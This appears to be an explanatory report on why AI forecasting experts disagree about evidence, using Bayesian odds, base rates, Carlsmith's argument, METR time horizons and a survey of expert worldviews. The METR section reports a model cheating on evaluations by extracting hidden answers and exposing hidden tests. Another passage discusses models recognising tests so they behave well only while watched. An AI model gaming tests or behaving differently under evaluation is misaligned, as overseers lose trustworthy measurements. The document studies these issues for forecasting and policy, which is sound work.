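# How experts on AI forecasting panels disagree about what counts as evidence

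## What AI forecasting panels ask, and what it means to disagree about evidence

An AI forecasting panel is a group of people that researchers recruit to make numerical forecasts of defined outcomes of artificial intelligence. Panelists may estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100, the year when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, or the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030. Policymakers consult experts on such questions because they have to make decisions before the outcomes are known.

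In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts as a group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while generalists with a record of accurate forecasting put it at 0.38%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the tournament's extensive debate brought the two groups little closer together.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the spread in forecasts to different definitions of human-level AI. But they also conclude that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations. Because the review synthesises other people's work, it can't establish how much each cause contributes.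 Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed and checked it. The remaining disagreement may be due to different evidence standards, meaning people's stated or implied rules for which kinds of evidence may move a forecast and by how much. For example, one expert might raise her forecast because of a careful argument about how goal-seeking machines would behave, while her colleague waits until somebody observes a machine behaving that way.

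### Surveys, repeated panels and tournaments

Researchers usually collect AI forecasts in one of three formats, the simplest of which is the one-off survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, giving each a random subset of the questions to keep the survey short. A one-off survey reaches many people but records their views only once, so researchers cannot observe what would lead two respondents who disagree to agree.

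*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated panel, which surveys the same people more than once. The surveys are monthly, with five or six questions each, and are planned to run for at least three years. Panellists explain each forecast in a short plain-text rationale. The organisers also planned to repeat earlier questions from the second year on, to follow individuals as well as the group. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the first such repeat, of a question the panel had answered in the summer of 2025.

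In a tournament, forecasters compete for accuracy, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Some tournaments add a moderated debate, in which participants read one another's reasons and may revise their forecasts. The organisers then have forecasts from before and after the debate, and a record of what participants told each other.

All three formats draw on domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of AI, AI policy, economics or a related field rather than for a forecasting record. The selection criteria vary. Grace and colleagues chose researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. Murphy and colleagues sought the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Their 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents,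 though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill.

Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists whom organisers choose for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those on the panel of Murphy and colleagues finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The rest earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Three hundred days is still far short of 2100, and the two groups disagree in part about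 whether habits that work for questions about next year's elections also suit a question about an unprecedented technology.

### Probabilities, dates and ranges

Panellists give a probability for yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given date. For a quantity, such as the best score of any AI system on a hard mathematics test, Murphy and colleagues ask for a range, given as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panellist who gives 40% as her 25th percentile thinks there is a one in four chance that the true score will fall below 40%. For some questions, panellists give only a single best estimate.

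Researchers can ask about timing by fixing the year and asking for the probability that a milestone arrives by then, or by fixing the probability and asking for the year. The choice greatly affects the answers, even though both versions describe the same probability curve. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two versions of a question about when machines will outperform people at every task. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance within 17. The evidence was the same for both groups, so the wording alone doubled the forecast time. Anyone who wants to attribute a gap between forecasts to the panellists' views of evidence first has to rule out wording effects like this.

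### Odds and Bayes' rule

To say how evidence should move a forecast, it helps to restate the forecast as odds, a probability divided by its complement, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, a probability of 10% to odds of 1/9, and a probability of 1% to odds of 1/99. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before she considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

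The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American death statistics. A randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year, or odds of about 0.0088. Learning that the person was at least 75 years old raises those odds. Of the people who died that year, 57% were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 10. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.089, or a probability of 8.2%.

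A ratio above 1 raises the forecast and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was, and in this framework that is all it means for evidence to be irrelevant. When several pieces of evidence are independent of one another, their ratios multiply. (Many researchers prefer to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because the multiplication then becomes addition.)

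Both halves of the ratio in the mortality example come from counting people. According to the same encyclopedia entry, people with different starting probabilities can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data if they know an objective chance or a frequency, or if the hypothesis logically entails the data. Any remaining disagreement then comes from their starting probabilities. Questions about AI catastrophe mostly meet none of these conditions. Nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI, some ruined and some not, in which to count how often a given warning sign appeared. The likelihood ratio is therefore a judgement, and two people can choose very different ratios without either making an arithmetic mistake.

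### Four ways to disagree

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios carry the full import of the evidence in Bayes' rule, and the only other influence on the result is how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. We can therefore sort disagreements by whether they are about the likelihood ratios or the prior plausibility of the hypotheses.

Two experts forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century may disagree about the facts behind a report that an AI system deceived its operators during a test. One believes the deception happened, while the other thinks a flaw in the test produced a misleading transcript. They are updating their forecasts on different events, and a better test could settle which of them is right.

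Experts may instead treat the report identically but still disagree because they started from different probabilities. If they all accept the report and give it a likelihood ratio of 3, an expert who began at 1% moves to about 3%, and one who began at 20% moves to about 43%.

They may instead disagree about how strongly the report counts as evidence. Suppose both began at 5%. One thinks harmless systems would often behave this way in an artificial test, gives the report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ends at about 7%. The other thinks harmless systems would rarely do so, gives it a ratio of 10, and ends at about 34%.

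Finally, experts may disagree over whether a kind of evidence counts at all. One may hold that a theoretical argument, which reasons from general premises to a forecast without any direct observation of the outcome, should never change a probability about the world. In the formula, this rule gives every such argument a ratio of 1. The rule is correct if clever people can build a plausible argument for a false conclusion about as easily as for a true one, because a plausible argument is then equally likely to exist either way. An expert who thinks that arguments for false conclusions tend to have detectable holes will reject the rule.

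Disagreements over strength and over admissibility are both disagreements about evidence standards. Refusing a kind of evidence is mathematically the limiting case of giving it little strength, but the two attitudes lead to different behaviour later. An expert who gives an argument a ratio of 1 because she has found an error in it may change her forecast if somebody repairs the error, while an expert who does not accept arguments as evidence at all will not.

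The sorting is less clean in practice because people choose what to count as their starting point. The entry on inductive logic includes simplicity, a reasonable causal mechanism and base rates (how often something has occurred in similar past cases) in prior plausibility. A theoretical argument can become part of it too. An expert who accepted an argument about AI ten years ago may no longer think of it as evidence. If she reports a starting probability of 15% and a colleague reports 1%, they appear to have different priors, but the gap comes from an old difference in their standards of evidence. A starting probability has a definite meaning only relative to a named piece of evidence that the person has not yet counted.

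### Two experts who both report 10%

Suppose a panel asks two experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and both know the same theoretical argument for expecting one. The first expert starts at 10%, perhaps from a broad sense of how often powerful technologies go badly wrong. She gives the argument no weight, which means a likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds stay at 1/9 and she reports 10%. The second expert starts at 1% but finds the argument impressive and gives it a likelihood ratio of 11. This raises his odds from 1/99 to 11/99, or 1/9, so he also reports 10%.

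| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 1% |
| Starting odds | 1/9 | 1/99 |
| Likelihood ratio for the argument | 1 | 11 |
| Odds after the argument | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Reported probability | 10% | 10% |
| After a second, independent argument with the same ratio | 10% | 55% |
| If somebody refutes the only argument | 10% | 1% |

A survey that recorded only the reported probability would show these two people agreeing, even though they hold opposite standards of evidence. Their probabilities will diverge as soon as the argument gets stronger or weaker. The reported probability isn't enough to work out how much weight each person gives the argument, because a single posterior is compatible with any likelihood ratio, given a suitable prior.

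Experts can also report different forecasts while sharing the same evidence standard. Suppose two experts both give the argument a ratio of 11, but one starts at 1% and the other at 0.1%. They will report 10% and about 1.1%, roughly a ninefold difference. In the tournament figures at the start, the AI experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38% in odds. The AI experts could have started with odds eight times higher, or they could have started level with the superforecasters and given a ratio of 8 to arguments that the superforecasters ignored, or there could be some mixture of the two. The group figures fit all of these explanations, and so would a larger sample of the same kind of figure.

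### What a study would have to collect

Asking experts for their reasons only partly solves this problem. In the example above, the first expert would presumably write about past technologies and the second about the argument, and a reader could see the difference. But a rationale is an expert's own account of her thinking, written after the fact and usually short (the experts on the panel of Murphy and colleagues averaged 92 words). A panellist may leave out the consideration that moved her most because she thinks it too obvious to mention. If she doesn't mention theoretical arguments, she could be rejecting them as a class, she could find the present ones weak, or she could have run out of time.

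Conditional forecasts come closer to measuring how much weight a panellist gives a piece of evidence. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Suppose a panellist puts catastrophe at 10% today, and at 25% if a certain test shows deception by 2028. Her odds are 1/9 today and 1/3 given that result. Dividing the second by the first gives her likelihood ratio for the result, 3, which doesn't depend on her starting probability. Panels can even apply the method to theoretical arguments, by asking for a forecast that supposes a panel of hostile reviewers spends a year on an argument and finds no error.

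The essay also warns that a conditional forecast is not a causal one. Catastrophe may be more likely in worlds where governments halt AI development, simply because governments would be more likely to halt it after a frightening accident. This is a serious defect for somebody choosing a policy, but mostly harmless for somebody studying evidence standards, because the likelihood ratio measures exactly what one event indicates about another. Some panellists will still answer the causal question by mistake. The bigger problem is that people have to predict their own reactions, and may predict them badly.

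Researchers can measure how much weight a panellist actually gives to new evidence by recording a forecast, presenting the evidence and recording the forecast again. The later odds divided by the earlier odds give that weight. Repeated panels come close to this design, but panellists answer months apart, and in between they read about new AI systems, new accidents and each other's forecasts. A shift from 10% to 15% therefore reflects everything that happened in the interval. To isolate the effect of one argument, researchers would have to take panellists who had not already heard it, show it to a random half and compare their forecasts with those of the other half.

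## Which kinds of evidence can support a forecast about AI

Forecasters use four kinds of evidence to estimate what AI will do: base rates, theoretical arguments, trends and capability demonstrations (observed tests or events in which an AI system does the thing in dispute). A catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases, so forecasters must judge how far evidence about other things applies to it, and experts differ greatly in those judgments.

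### Base rates

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that an insurer's choice of data might change the estimate by about 20%, a small enough difference for insurance.

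Political events are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so before, but a forecaster could still compare Greece's case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Tetlock defends such comparisons even for shocks like the collapse of the Soviet Union.

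Base rates appeal mainly because they keep forecasters from being carried away by a vivid story. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made this case in 2023, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI risks analyzed using historical catastrophe base rates*. He counted past events that killed large numbers of people or wiped out species, and found recurring causes such as natural disasters, war and new self-replicating organisms.

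With AI, the first difficulty is choosing a reference class. Suppose one forecaster treats AI as a powerful new technology and lists 50 earlier ones, none of which ended human control of the planet. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so she gets 1/52, or about 2%. Another forecaster treats AI as a more capable species. He lists ten cases in which such a species moved into a less capable one's habitat, finds four in which the less capable species died out, and gets 5/12, or about 42%. These counts are invented, but they show how two forecasters can count correctly and still differ twentyfold because they disagree about what AI resembles.

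Well-known defenders of the species comparison point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, mostly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process of building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the alternative comparisons, because they think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

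A forecaster might use the safety record of AI systems so far, but short records are weak evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. If every flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row. A safety record is even weaker evidence if the next system differs greatly from the earlier ones.

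### Theoretical arguments

A forecaster without a good reference class can reason about causes instead, which sometimes works very well. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and how the prediction motivated people to look for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar argument about asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe.

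Nobody has equations like these for AI. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead divided the argument into premises and estimated a probability for each. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

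| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
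| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

An error in any premise's probability changes the product by the same proportion. Raising the third premise's probability from 40% to 50% increases the result by a quarter, to 6.4%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives 12%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

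Two people can both accept theoretical arguments as evidence and still arrive at probabilities that differ by a factor of about a hundred, because moderate disagreements about each premise compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of six premises a 90% probability arrives at 53%, while someone who gives each 42% arrives at about 0.5%.

Sceptics conclude that a long chain of premises is too fragile to support a forecast. But splitting a claim into many steps can also make the answer too low, a problem the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything 99% likely. If they give 90% to each of ten steps that deserve 99%, they end up with 35% instead of 90%. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, the later premises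 might be much more likely than they look today. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For this reason, Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide steps that really do all have to be true.

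Forecasters who are unsure about the premises also have to choose how to average their estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses conditional probabilities whose uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.3%. The ordinary average is about 15%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 3%. Readers commenting on the paper disputed the use of the geometric mean as a default. They have a good point if the question is how likely the catastrophe is, because in the example it would happen about 15% of the time.

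More careful arithmetic can't answer every objection. According to FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thinks most of the older arguments rely on toy thought experiments and vague concepts, such as "optimisation power". A premise with no clear meaning can't be given a meaningful probability. Carlsmith concedes that his own premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He also has a background sense that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and he worries that most of the people he discusses them with already share his concern about AI.

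Researchers can partly answer Garfinkel by turning premises into testable claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training. An expert who gives no weight to the argument as a whole might still change her forecast if a test confirmed that claim. The last two premises in the table are harder to test because a direct test would require the disaster to happen.

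### Trend extrapolation

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend assumes that a measured quantity will keep growing at roughly its past rate. She doesn't need to know why it has been growing, and others can check her number fairly soon. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports that her January prediction of how long a software task AI could handle in 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The prediction erred by underestimating progress, though a sceptic could still count it as a miss.

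She was predicting the 50% time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit research group METR uses to track AI progress. METR gives an AI system coding tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to about a day, then calculates the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the measure is not how long the system can keep running.

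In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon using three different rules for handling these attempts.

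| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported; beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated had left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Under the usual scoring rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by its developer's rival Anthropic. If METR counted cheating as success, the estimate would be about 24 times higher, or four and a half doublings. For a forecaster who thinks the horizon doubles every four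 months, the choice of scoring rule alone would move the forecast date of a later milestone by a year and a half.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model when the measurement fails, but a forecaster can't then count GPT-5.6 Sol as new evidence for the trend, because METR had already used the trend to interpret the result. METR's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is better evidence for the trend because METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and found that it was in line with the trend. METR used that finding to support a judgement of low risk.

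The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold. A system that fails half the time cannot do most jobs unsupervised, and a project that needs five such tasks in a row to succeed will succeed about 3% of the time. This is a strong objection to treating a horizon of 11 hours as the ability to replace a person for 11 hours, but a weaker one to a forecast of the rate of progress. If the horizons at 50% and at a stricter threshold grow at the same rate, using the stricter threshold only delays the forecast by a fixed time. A low success rate may also be enough where people can easily check the work and ask the system to try again.

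Scoring rules and success bars don't settle whether the trend will continue, and FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) takes its title from the disagreement over that question. Its author, Samuel Hammond, recalls seeing ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as the first sign of a fast-approaching tsunami, when most people dismissed language models. He had little direct evidence at the time about the systems that came later, so his case depended on accepting extrapolation.

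### Capability demonstrations

Many people who distrust theories and trends will change their minds when they see an AI system do something. A demonstration can refute a claim that no system can do it, but its implications for other situations are much less clear.

A test often measures something other than its name suggests. Casper and colleagues cite a review of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general abilities. Exams have a similar problem. Over 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96% under that definition, but think exam scores don't even let us predict whether AI will replace workers.

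Experts can also agree on what happened in a test and disagree about whether it should raise or lower a forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is direct evidence that the model will exploit flaws in a test, at least under METR's prompts, which METR believes can affect how often it cheats. It doesn't show that the model would try to gain power outside the test. METR found the episode partly reassuring because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI caught it, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

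How strongly a passed behaviour test counts as evidence of safety depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a safe model is to pass than a dangerous one. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass divides the odds of danger by almost five. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it also passes 95% of the time, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Even an expert who says she goes only by demonstrations therefore needs a theory of whether the model can recognise a test and would behave differently outside it.

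### Engineering and philosophy

Steinhardt described a related split among machine-learning researchers in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), between what he calls the Engineering and Philosophy approaches. The Engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or minor ones that will probably get worse. The Philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible today, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

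Engineers and philosophers sometimes reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Both expect trouble from AI systems with the wrong objectives, but engineers believe this because of examples such as Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers believe it because of conceptual arguments.

Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, and he argues on empirical grounds for taking thought experiments seriously. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew larger. A researcher who trusts that record should expect future systems to differ in kind from current ones and to fail in ways that nobody can yet observe. Some failures may appear too quickly for researchers to wait for them. He also thinks the Philosophy side underrates data, because researchers can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones.

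Under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a later post in the series, a reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for these changes came from engineering, and asked for any evidence that philosophy makes better predictions. Steinhardt replied that each approach has strengths and limitations. He thought researchers by default relied on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he preferred a mix closer to 50/50. This standard is unusually explicit, but it doesn't provide the track record the reader asked for. Steinhardt's own later work includes a good deal of empiricism, such as a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong about analysing long transcripts of AI agents.

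### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a reliable model, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think induction fails for AI extinction because there is no suitable reference class, and deduction fails because there is no theory like the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. That leaves forecasters' judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 75th percentile of the AI experts' forecasts was 12%, at least a hundred times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts.

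Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't make these forecasts credible. Their thought experiment has two forecasters, each predicting a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. This affects only one event in a hundred, and even then it lowers her score very little. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the average difference between the two is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck changes the scores far more than that. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

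These huge numbers depend on the assumption that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on every event with a probability above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. The same calculation then gives roughly 100,000 forecasts for the logarithmic score. If every question is about an event rarer than 1%, about a thousand forecasts are enough. A panel could ask a thousand such questions, so it could in principle detect exaggeration of rare risks. But this doesn't answer the other objection, that skill at forecasting rare bankruptcies or earthquakes may not carry over to AI.

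The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) soon accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and does not require a set of past cases. This criticism largely misses their argument, which is that governments need reasons they can explain to the people whose freedom they restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they do not object to AI risk forecasting as an academic activity.

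A product manager at Metaculus argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful in practice because they let observers track who predicts AI progress accurately and can complement other tools such as scenario planning. The benefit is clearest for milestones that arrive within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting.

A reader who commented on their essay raised a harder objection to answer, asking how the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. Their essay does rely on such a judgement. They also argue that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, which doesn't require an estimate. But that principle is about what governments may do, so an expert could accept it and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

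### Evidence for a forecast and evidence for a law

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy involves the same distinction. In September 2024, amid debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, seventeen researchers including Narayanan published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They wanted studies of marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

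Transformer noted that many people calling for more evidence doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic, and that their calls implied leaving catastrophic risks alone until researchers learned more. Casper and colleagues developed this argument further. They say the available evidence is a biased sample because some harms are hard to measure and companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to be suspicious of similar demands about AI, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

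Casper and colleagues mainly propose setting different standards of evidence for different laws. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can justify postponing it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues think ignorance is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because the rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. They answer the objection that the measures would burden companies by saying that major developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones. They also respond to the concern that the information might lead to stricter laws, arguing that this would happen only if policymakers found it persuasive.

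The two groups agree on more than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended more transparency, incident reporting and possibly a registry of capable models. They proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance which policy response should follow each finding, so that people could agree on what to do if a capability appeared without agreeing on how likely it was. The blueprint still depends on someone obtaining the findings, and a developer may have a say in whether they are published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information.

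## Surveys that sort AI experts into worldview clusters

Steinhardt described his engineers and philosophers from experience, without counting them. Other researchers have used surveys to look for worldview clusters, which are groups of respondents whose answers to many questions are more like each other's than like other people's. If the experts who trust theoretical arguments formed such a cluster, a survey could show how large it is and what else its members believe. Severin Field (2025) reports two clusters among AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. One sees AI as a controllable tool and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

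### Field's survey

Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses (roughly 10%). Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his study.

Respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning (such as logistic regression) and four from AI safety (such as instrumental convergence). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, including self-preservation. Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. Field defined artificial general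 intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Field took the statements from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to extract the interviewees' objections, then reworded the nine main ones. The table gives the ratings made before the reading.

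| Statement | Agree | Mean, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
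| 5. Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

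Every mean in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), and every mean in the industry column is a whole number of fourteenths, so Field almost certainly averaged only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. Seven people are enough to confirm the largest difference, which is on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers and academics differ on this by 1.7 points, more than three standard errors. But most of these safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and people who choose to work on AI risk can be expected to take it seriously. The 0.3-point difference between academics and industry on the same statement is within sampling error.

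### How Field found the two clusters

According to Field, people with the tool view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They would like AGI sooner and know less AI safety vocabulary. People with the agent view compare future AIs to species rather than to software. They expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build AGI.

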